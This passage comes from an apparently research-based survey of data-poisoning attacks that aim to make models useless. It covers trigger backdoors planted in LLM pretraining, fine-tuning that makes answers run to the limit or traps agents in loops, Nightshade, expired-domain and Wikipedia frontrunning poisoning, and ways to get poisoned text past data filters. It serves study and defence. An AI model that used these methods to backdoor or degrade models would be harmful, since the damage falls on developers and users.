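Ordering attacks require control of part of the system that delivers the data, such as the disk, the file system, the storage manager or the code that draws random batches. Someone who only contributes data doesn't have this access. With it, an attacker could do many other kinds of damage, but changing the order leaves every file intact, so a check for altered data wouldn't detect the attack. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers verify where the randomness in their batches comes from.

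### Whether it was the first such attack

Bouaziz and colleagues' broad claim to the first availability attack on a neural network through data poisoning is wrong, even by their own standard of chance-level accuracy. Fowl and colleagues had already used adversarial poisons to reduce networks' accuracy below chance, without knowing the victim's architecture or optimiser or seeing its weights.

Bouaziz and colleagues had good reason to dismiss the rival attack of Liu and colleagues. Even when that attack altered every image, a network trained on CIFAR-10 by ordinary supervised learning still reached 37.34% accuracy. But Liu and colleagues also tested the adversarial poisons of Fowl and colleagues and reported an accuracy of 6.94% for them, a result that Bouaziz and colleagues don't mention.

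Shumailov and colleagues had also reduced networks to near-chance accuracy in 2021, using only clean data. They call this poisoning, but it is a different kind of attack under the definition used here, in which a poisoner supplies or alters data points.

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* adapted poisoned images to a network's current weights in 2021, before Bouaziz and colleagues did. The network was a ResNet-18 that had already trained on clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs. The attacker altered the images in a series of batches to make the network sensitive to one final batch, which then lowered its accuracy from 81.34% to 69.35% in a single step. When the attacker could alter only a tenth of each batch, accuracy after the final step was about 75%. The much larger drop to 27.66% in the same paper came from false gradients, so it doesn't count as data poisoning either.

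The claim to be first does hold for an attacker who controls a minority of the data and sends data points instead of gradients, because no earlier attack described here had reduced a neural network to chance under those two conditions. The published paper's abstract includes both conditions and adds that the attack is a worst case. The preprint by Bouaziz and colleagues had listed "the first data poisoning availability attack on neural networks" among its contributions. The published version drops the word "first" from that entry and limits the result to "our worst-case threat model", but its section on earlier work still contains the broader claim.

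## Experiments on language models and image generators

A language model or image generator is useless if it answers ordinary requests with gibberish, text that never ends or pictures unrelated to the prompt. Researchers also use the term "denial of service" for attacks that produce gibberish only in response to a trigger, but those attacks don't meet this definition. These models don't choose from a short list of classes, so they have no accuracy that could fall to 10%.

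A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It learns to predict the next token, first from a vast collection of mostly web text (pretraining) and then from smaller sets of selected examples that turn it into an assistant (fine-tuning). Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A language model is at chance level when it gives every token the same probability. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that would be a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of about 10.8.

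Researchers also use perplexity to detect gibberish. They use a working model to score text written by a suspect model. High perplexity means that the working model assigns the text a low probability, which is a sign of gibberish.

### Gibberish after a trigger

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. Every poisoned document imitated a chat in which the user's message contained a trigger and the assistant replied with random characters. The attacker did not know the architecture or the chat format that the developer would use later, and could not control where the documents appeared in the training data.

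After pretraining, the developer fine-tuned each model on good answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers, without any poison. The backdoor survived both stages. With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, up to 100% of the replies to prompts with the trigger were gibberish, defined as text with a perplexity above 100 under Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Poisoning 0.01% of the tokens worked about as well, and the attack was still clearly effective at 0.001%, or one million tokens.

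Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced gibberish no more often than clean ones, and their scores on standard benchmarks did not differ significantly. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that publishers could put such a trigger on their web pages to stop assistants that retrieve the pages from writing anything useful about them. This would deny service only for those pages.

A year later, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how the amount of poison needed depends on model size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got more text, normally about 20 tokens per weight. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of a genuine text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

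The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 such documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and Souly and colleagues considered an increase of 50 enough to make the text noticeably worse. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning into an assistant. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

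These attackers wanted the models to behave normally without the trigger, which probably also explains why so few documents are enough. Clean text never contains the trigger, so no amount of it produces a gradient that opposes what the model learns about the trigger. An attacker who wants gibberish in reply to ordinary prompts lacks this advantage, because almost every clean document trains the model to write coherently. The 250-document result is therefore not evidence that 250 documents could make a model useless in general.

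### Answers that run to the limit

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, targeted the length of a model's answers instead of their quality. They first asked seven models for very long outputs, such as a word repeated 16,000 times. The models either refused or stopped early, at under 2,000 tokens on average. Further tests suggested that how long a model's answers can get depends on the length of the longest answers in its fine-tuning data.

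The attacker can raise that limit with one example. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on nine normal examples and one that paired a request for repetition with an answer filling the maximum of 16,384 tokens. This cost less than a dollar. The table compares the result with that of fine-tuning on ten normal examples.

| Requests to GPT-4o | Length after normal fine-tuning | Length after poisoning | Quality score out of 10, normal and poisoned |
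|---|---|---|---|
| "Repeat this word" | 489 tokens | 16,384 tokens | – |
| Ordinary requests (WizardLM) | 321 tokens | 316 tokens | 9.4 and 9.4 |
| Ordinary requests (MT-Bench) | 214 tokens | 205 tokens | 9.3 and 9.3 |

The poisoned model ignored the requested number of repetitions and always wrote until it reached the limit. An answer of 16,384 tokens is about 34 times as long as before. The attack uses up the operator's computing time and energy, which grow roughly in proportion to the answer's length, and may keep other users waiting. But the attacker still has to send the requests, and people who ask for anything else get the same service as before.

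The method also failed for some kinds of answer. Poisoned examples with a long article or a long piece of source code did not produce extremely long outputs, even when the test repeated the instruction from the fine-tuning data. An attacker who publishes the model, and so controls the whole fine-tuning process, has other options. Gao and colleagues removed the end-of-answer marker from poisoned examples that contained a trigger, and the model then wrote without stopping whenever the trigger appeared. The same approach trapped software agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) in endless loops. These are availability attacks in NIST's broader sense, but they don't make a model useless for ordinary requests.

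### Random text in the pretraining data

Noise without a trigger is a more direct test of general damage. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models of GPT-2's size (124 million weights) on web text mixed with sequences of random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when 5% of the data was noise, and by about 1% when 20% was noise. For a model with a clean loss of 3, a 1% increase would raise the perplexity from 20.1 to 20.7.

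Part of this small increase arose because the noisy models were trained on less clean text in the same number of steps. The noise also had little effect on text classification. When Ru and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the models' internal features, average accuracy across four datasets was 71.16% with the clean model and 71.26% with the one trained on 20% noise.

Their explanation is that clean text and random text hardly overlap, so the noise works rather like a trigger. The model can learn that a run of random tokens is followed by more of them without changing how it predicts the next word in normal text.

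In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) removed that separation by inserting random tokens at random positions inside every document, so that the tokens appeared in the middle of normal sentences. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights and repeated each setting with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest value so far for at least 600 steps.

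No run on clean data diverged, but some runs with noise did:

- A ten-layer model with 540 million weights never diverged at 30% noise and always diverged at 70%.
- A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion weights diverged in 15% of its runs, or three out of 20, at only 5% noise.
- Noise drawn from only five different tokens caused more divergence than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary, and it made little difference which five they were.
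- Inserting noise caused more divergence than overwriting genuine tokens with it.
- Adding layers made models much more fragile, while making the layers wider had little effect.

The 5% result comes closer than any other in these language-model experiments to general failure with little poison, but it falls short in two ways. First, a loss 0.5 above its lowest value means a perplexity about 65% higher, which can ruin a training run but is far below the tens of thousands that random guessing would give. Second, although only 5% of the tokens were noise, every document contained some. Someone who publishes their own pages can't insert tokens into everyone else's, so the setting resembles that of unlearnable examples, where the attacker alters the whole training set.

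A simple existing technique, QK-layernorm, prevented every divergence in the 540-million-weight model, even at 70% noise. A transformer, the standard design for language models, determines which earlier tokens to use by multiplying two lists of numbers, called queries and keys. These products grew very large in the unstable models, and QK-layernorm rescales the queries and keys before the transformer multiplies them. Models with QK-layernorm still predicted clean text best when trained on clean data, so Zhang, Garg and colleagues recommend cleaning the data wherever possible.

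### How the damage grows with the share of poison

Triggered poison can also have a side effect on normal text if there is enough of it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text with poisoned chats mixed in. In these chats a trigger led to random characters or to French. The clean documents all stayed in the data. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law:

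Δ ≈ C · α^a

Here α is the poison's share of all tokens (ε in the paper), and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a measures how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison's share falls. Reducing the poison from 10% to 1% makes the damage 100 times smaller if a = 2, but only 10 times smaller if a = 1.

A simple argument gives a = 2. The poison shifts the trained weights by a distance proportional to α. The clean model is at a minimum of the clean loss, so the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues proved that the exponent is generally 2 if the loss is smooth and the minimum is well defined. Their measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, so real training probably breaks one of these conditions.

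They propose that rare examples are responsible, and show how in a simplified model. Suppose the learner limits the influence of any single example to a cap τ. A higher cap preserves more of what rare clean examples teach, so the error from cutting them off shrinks as τ^(−β). But it also lets each poisoned example pull harder, so the error from poison grows as α · τ^γ. The constants β and γ depend on the data. The two errors are equal when

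τ = α^(−1/(β + γ))

At that cap, each error is proportional to α^(β/(β + γ)). The loss grows with the square of the error, so

a = 2β / (β + γ)

With β = γ = 1, for example, the exponent is 1. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that limited training time acts as a similar cap in language models.

An exponent below 2 would mean that small amounts of poison do more harm relative to large amounts than the simple argument predicts, but not that the harm is large. The study concerns small losses of quality and offers no evidence of a point at which the models suddenly fail.

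### Corrupted examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, so an attacker can supply a larger share of them. *Train in Vain* (2026) tested a method that owners of source code could use against people who train on it without permission. The method changes the code so that it still works but is bad training material. When 10% of the examples were poisoned, models solved clearly fewer programming tasks than after clean fine-tuning. With only 1% poisoned, StarCoderBase, an open model for writing code, did about as well as before fine-tuning. The attack removed the benefit of fine-tuning, but the developer still had the original model's abilities.

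*DistillGuard* (2026) reports even less damage from corrupted answers. Its experiments simulated a company that trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model, while the competitor deliberately corrupts some of those answers.

| Corrupted answers | Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.84 | 66.6% | 91.5% |
| 15% | 7.75 | 65.6% | 89.0% |
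| 30% | 7.63 | 66.6% | 93.9% |

Even with 30% of the answers corrupted, the model's conversation score was 93% of its score with clean answers, and its programming score was slightly higher than with clean answers.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) describes one experiment that did end in incoherent text. Researchers continued pretraining existing assistants on data containing false facts. The models first learned to defend the false facts fluently. After long training, typically more than 1,000 steps, they began to repeat themselves and lose coherence, while still giving the false answers. The paper attributes this to the extra training overwriting the models' ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Long training on ordinary text could have a similar effect, so the false facts may not have been the main cause.

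### Nightshade and single concepts

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, but an attacker might not need millions of poisoned ones to have an effect. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Nightshade* that only a small fraction of the training pictures concern any one subject. In LAION-Aesthetic, a popular collection of 600 million captioned images, the word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of the captions, and more than 92% of the nouns each appear in less than 0.04%.

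Nightshade is a tool for artists and other owners who want to deter companies from training on their pictures without permission. To make a model draw cats when someone asks for dogs, the owner proceeds as follows:

1. The owner collects real dog photographs whose captions are closely tied to the word "dog".
2. The owner asks an existing image generator for "a photo of a cat" and keeps the results as anchors.
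3. The owner slightly alters each dog photograph until its internal features, as an image generator computes them, resemble those of a cat anchor. A limit on visible change keeps it looking like a dog.
4. The owner publishes the altered photographs with their original captions.

This method resembles the class-targeted adversarial poisons for classifiers, except that the owner alters only a small part of the training data. Because the anchors are typical cat pictures, the poisoned images all push the model in the same direction, whereas genuine dog pictures vary a lot, so their effects partly cancel out.

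Shan and colleagues trained one model from scratch on a million captioned images and updated three existing models, including Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), with 100,000 new images each. When prompted for the poisoned subject, the models drew the wrong thing 70–80% of the time with 50 poisoned images and more than 84% of the time with 200. A simpler attack, which paired cat pictures with dog captions, required 500 to 1,000 images. Unlike in the trigger attacks on language models, clean examples of the same concept counteract Nightshade's poisoned images. The number of poisoned images needed grew in proportion to the number of related clean images, and averaged about 2% of that number.

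Poisoning one concept also harmed related ones. With 100 poisoned images of one subject, SDXL failed 76% of the time on the most closely related concepts but only 5% of the time on distant ones, no more than a clean model does. This is a targeted attack, since users who ask for unrelated concepts still get what they want.

### Defences against Nightshade

Shan and colleagues tested several defences against 300 poisoned images per concept. The filters below wrongly flagged 10% of the clean images.

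| Defence | Share of poison detected | Effect on the attack's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove images with unusually high loss | 47% | Falls by less than 5% |
| Remove images that don't match their captions | 47% | Falls by less than 4% |
| Look for unusual gradients | Less than 32% | – |
| Replace all captions with automatic ones | – | Falls by less than 6% |

Removing 47% of the poison left 159 images per concept, still enough for the attack to work. The caption filter worked much better on pictures of cats with dog captions, detecting 89% of them. Recaptioning the images didn't help because the captioning tool still recognised the dogs in the altered photographs and labelled them correctly, as the attack requires. Training on clean data afterwards also did little. A model poisoned with 500 images still failed 84% of the time on the poisoned concept after training on 200,000 more clean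 images.

Nightshade's developers ran these tests themselves, and they acknowledge that a company could build a better filter specifically for these images. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) analyses the patterns that Nightshade and similar tools add to pictures, which such a filter might look for. As with unlearnable examples, companies can keep the pictures until a better defence exists.

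### Hundreds of poisoned concepts

Shan and colleagues also claim that enough separate attacks can disable a text-to-image model for all prompts. They picked nouns at random, added 100 poisoned images for each, and measured overall quality with two scores. The alignment score measures how well pictures match their prompts. FID measures how far the generated pictures as a group differ from real ones, so lower is better. The table gives their results for SDXL, with the shares of poison calculated from the 100,000 clean images in the update.

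| Poisoned concepts | Poisoned images | ε | α | Alignment score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10% | 9% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 25% | 20% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 50% | 33% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| A model that outputs random noise | – | – | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

The last row shows chance level. With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL did worse on both measures than AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017. With 500, it was almost as bad as random noise. An FID of 49.4 is surprisingly good for pure noise, which usually scores in the hundreds, so the alignment score is probably the more reliable measure. The example pictures support the alignment score. With 500 to 1,000 poisoned concepts, the model produced what looked like noise even for prompts that nobody had attacked, such as "a person" and "a painting".

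Each attack affects only its own concept and related ones, so the general failure must come from the combined effect of many attacks. Shan and colleagues suggest that the mismatched pictures and captions damage the parts of the model that link words to regions of an image, but they leave finding the cause to later work. According to *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), other researchers have since studied this collapse, which they call "implosion", and attribute it to conflicting training data about which images match which words. The same paper reports that one group has made implosion the goal of a poisoning attack. *Awakening the Hydra* is about how to plant many backdoors without causing it.

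A minority of poison has made an image generator useless, if random output is the standard for uselessness. The attacker prepared the images once and didn't follow the victim's weights during training, and so was much weaker than the per-step attacker in the later work of Bouaziz and colleagues. But the attacker supplied a third of the update, compared with the per-step attacker's 1% of each batch, and knew the original model, whose features the poisoned images were designed to exploit. With 200 images per concept, attacks on single concepts still worked at least 72% of the time when the attacker used a different model. The tests of general failure don't show how much using a different model would affect the result.

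SDXL was also trained on more than 600 million images before the update, so its owner could discard the damaged version and restore the old one. A developer who trains from scratch has no earlier version to restore. Shan and colleagues report that similar degradation in the model trained from scratch took 500 poisoned concepts, or 50,000 poisoned images among a million clean ones (α = 4.8%).

No experiment described here has done the same to a language model. Random text mixed into the training data barely affected ordinary predictions, and the training runs that failed at 5% noise had noise in every document. A test comparable to Nightshade's would use poisoned documents that contradict clean text on hundreds of common subjects, leave all other documents unchanged, and measure how well the model answers ordinary questions.

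## What attackers can reach in practice, and what has happened

The attacker who ruined a classifier with 1% poison could read the network's weights at every training step and add new images to every batch. Few outsiders have such access to a real system. Most can only publish material that a developer might collect, or join a system that learns from its users. Bouaziz and colleagues note that gradient attacks, in which the attacker sends false gradients, threaten far fewer systems than data poisoning does.

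### Expired domains and Wikipedia edits

Hundreds of papers on poisoning assume that the attacker can change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could do this.

The first attack is called split-view poisoning. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. When a website's owner lets its domain name lapse, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. The buyer can't change the captions but can read them in advance.

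Carlini and colleagues found that, at 2023 prices, an attacker spending $60 a year on domains could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.01% and 0.61% of a dataset (the paper also gives a range of 0.02–0.79%), with the largest shares in old datasets of celebrity faces. The poison reaches only people who download the data after the purchase. The researchers bought a few domains from each dataset, served no images, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

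These shares are large enough for targeted attacks but far smaller than the shares that have made a model useless. In a simulation, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, changed how a model classified one chosen picture 60% of the time. The expired domains together held 0.71% of LAION-400M's images, and many of those domains were not for sale. The image generator that Nightshade's developers trained from scratch degraded badly only when 4.8% of its training images were poisoned.

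The second route, frontrunning, targets datasets built from snapshots of a site that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on copies that Wikipedia makes twice a month. Wikipedia copies the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict when a given article will be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes, and edit it just beforehand. The copy keeps the edit even if a volunteer soon reverses it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They made no edits, and they expect that limits on editing and bans on suspicious accounts would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

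Six of the image datasets have since added hashes, digital fingerprints that change if a file changes at all, so developers can check for replaced images and discard them. But websites also resize and re-encode images for harmless reasons, which changes their hashes too. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million still online, most of them probably harmless. Three datasets published after the warning had no hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order or holding each copy back for a day so that volunteers could correct it. They informed Wikipedia but do not report that it adopted either measure.

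### Comments on other people's pages

Language models learn mostly from much broader collections, such as Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. An attacker can reach many of these pages by posting comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many automated comments would end up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of 181,857 pages. When they simulated poisoned comments there, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to select good text:

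3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

That is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set for language models. An attacker who poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles would reach only about 0.004% of that dataset.

The 0.13% is a share of whole pages, based on the assumption that the attacker tries every page with a comment section. The poisoned comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so their share of the text would be much smaller. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed poison meant to make a model produce nonsense but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. An attacker using comments therefore has a better chance of spreading a falsehood than of breaking the model.

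### Phones that train a shared model

Federated learning gives outsiders more direct access, because the server sends the current model to users' devices. Earlier researchers often tested attackers who controlled up to 25% of the devices. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) notes that for Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones.

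They consider 0.1% of devices a realistic upper limit for an attacker who poisons the data on them, and 0.01% for one who sends false updates. Sending false updates requires breaking into the device's software. On a system of that size, 0.01% is 100,000 phones. At their price of about $25 per cheap phone, the hardware alone would cost $2.5 million. The table gives the accuracy they report when the server simply averages the updates. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records.

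| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of devices | False updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the FEMNIST losses as about five points for poisoned data and two for false updates.)

Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that the server picks only a few devices in each round, so most rounds include no attacker. With 50 devices per round and 0.01% of all devices compromised, an attacker takes part in about one round in 200.

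The accuracies in the table come from each model's best round. Under plain averaging, the attackers multiplied their false updates by enormous numbers, and Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that a single such update completely poisons the model and stops further learning. The figures for false updates therefore mostly show how well the model did before the first successful attack. An operator who tests every version and goes back to the best one would get these accuracies, but one who keeps the last version could have a useless model.

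Clipping long updates takes little computation and largely solves this problem. With clipping, neither kind of attack reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point, even with 1% of the devices compromised. In a separate test, 0.1% of the devices sent false updates over 5,000 rounds, and accuracy fell by less than five points. Limiting how much data each device can contribute also made poisoned data nearly harmless.

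Federated learning is the closest real counterpart to the per-step experiments, because a compromised phone can read the current weights whenever the server selects it. Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss the threat of an attacker using this knowledge to make poisoned data, since anyone with that much control over a phone could send a more harmful false update. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that an attacker may still prefer poisoned data because false updates are easier to flag as suspicious. Someone who submits poisoned data can reveal the whole dataset and prove that they computed the update correctly.

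### The argument that safe learning has a limit

Farhadkhani and colleagues present their equivalence proof as an answer to critics, including Shejwalkar and colleagues. They also think attackers can control many more participants than critics assume, because fake accounts are easy to create. Facebook reported removing about six billion in 2019. Much of the disagreement arises because Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already has adequate protection against fake accounts. Faking participants is expensive if each must be a phone that can prove it is genuine, but not if each needs only an e-mail address.

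In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue that no large model can be both highly accurate and secure if it learns from unverified users who differ widely. Their argument uses the same kind of limit as Farhadkhani and colleagues' impossibility result. If f of N users are malicious and each user contributes a vector of length at most Δ, the error in the average can reach about Δ · f/(N − f). For a model with a trillion weights, they take Δ² to be about a trillion, so if one user in 1,000 is malicious, the squared error can reach about a million.

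That number is large mainly because the model has so many weights. A squared error of one million is a distance of 1,000, which is only 0.1% of Δ (one million). An error of this size might still do harm if an attacker could repeat it at every step in a well-chosen direction. The theorem doesn't show that this would happen, because it concerns a single average, not the performance of a trained model.

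The two positions are compatible. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured little damage when attackers were few and the tasks had agreed answers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues focus on tasks where honest users disagree, such as recommending videos or completing sentences. They also warn that generative AI makes fake accounts cheaper to run, so attackers may not remain a minority.

### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, activists launched Poison Fountain, a service that supplies corrupted material for websites to feed to AI companies' web crawlers. Futurism, citing The Register, reported that the project aims to sabotage AI models through their training data. According to The Register's source, the project's members work for major US AI companies.

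*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of its output. They found invented facts, misused software functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples it generated. When they ran the samples through the public filters used for StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. The filters check a document's format but not whether its content is correct.

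They also studied "tarpits", which trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages. Only 16.4% of tarpit text passed the filters at first, but 91.9% passed once they added a full stop to the end of each paragraph.

Some of this material has already reached public archives. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three addresses that users had disclosed on Reddit, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a published training set. There may be more from undisclosed addresses, but 564 documents are a tiny fraction of an archive of billions. Although 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models, those documents all shared a trigger.

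Zhang and colleagues studied whether the material reaches training data and survives filtering, not whether it harms a model. Neither their findings nor the news reports cited here contain evidence that Poison Fountain has made any model worse. The fine-tuning experiments with corrupted code suggest that it would need to make up a much larger share of the training data to do so, since even 1% did little.

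### Incidents so far

No source cited here documents a case where poisoned data made a deployed model unusable. To check whether someone had already used expired domains to poison two large image datasets, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only match in the first dataset belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement, and they found nothing malicious in the second.

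People have made AI systems repeat falsehoods. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who published an invented ranking of journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and saw leading chatbots repeat it within 24 hours. That is too fast for ordinary training, so the chatbots had probably found the page through live web search. In both cases the systems still worked for other questions.

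Propaganda has also entered archives that developers use for training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted about 40,000 English-language items from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab expects this to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Propagandists need the model to keep working so that people will read its answers.

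The lack of known cases is reasonable evidence that no widely used model has stayed in service after poisoning ruined it, because users would have noticed. It is much weaker evidence about failures before release, because a company whose training run collapsed would have little reason to announce it and might blame a software fault or a bad learning rate without suspecting poisoning. It is also weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do, since few people may have seriously tried.

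### Whether a ruined model gives the attack away

Availability attacks tend to be noticed, because a useless model fails its tests. This is a good reason to discount the most extreme outcome, but only if the tests are reliable. Adversarial poisons, for example, can go unnoticed if the test images come from the same poisoned collection. In federated learning, the operator may not have a representative test set, because the data stay on users' devices.

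Weaker attacks are harder to notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that would have reached 85% accuracy but reaches only 78–82% under attack. The operator never sees the 85% and may assume that the lower figure is the best the model can do. A competitor could profit from the reduced accuracy for a long time, although the model is far from useless.

A developer who detects the damage can go back to an earlier version or to saved weights, but further training may fail again if the poison is still in the data. Graf and colleagues note that removing the effects of poisoned pretraining data may require retraining from scratch, which means paying for the computation twice and releasing the model late. That delay may be enough for an attacker who wants to slow down a competitor.

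Retraining helps only if the developer first finds the poison, and ordinary filters may miss it, as tests of Poison Fountain's code show. A visible collapse at least gives the developer something to trace. Suppose that one of 64 data sources is poisoned and that training on half the data is enough to reproduce the failure. By testing half of the remaining sources each time, the developer can find the poisoned one in six runs. If each run uses half as much compute as the original, the search uses three times as much as the training run that failed. Smaller test models would need less compute, but they may not fail in the same way. For example, shallow language models tolerated random tokens that made deeper ones unstable.

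The self-exposure argument is weakest for systems that learn continuously, such as spam filters and recommendation services. If a system puts each update into service immediately, users are affected before anyone has tested it. A system that updates every hour but gets a full check once a day could give bad answers for almost 24 hours. The operator can prevent this by testing each update on trusted data before release and rejecting any that fail. But an attacker who keeps sending poisoned data can make the operator reject one update after another. The old model then stays in service and gradually becomes outdated, which matters most for a spam filter because spammers keep changing their messages.
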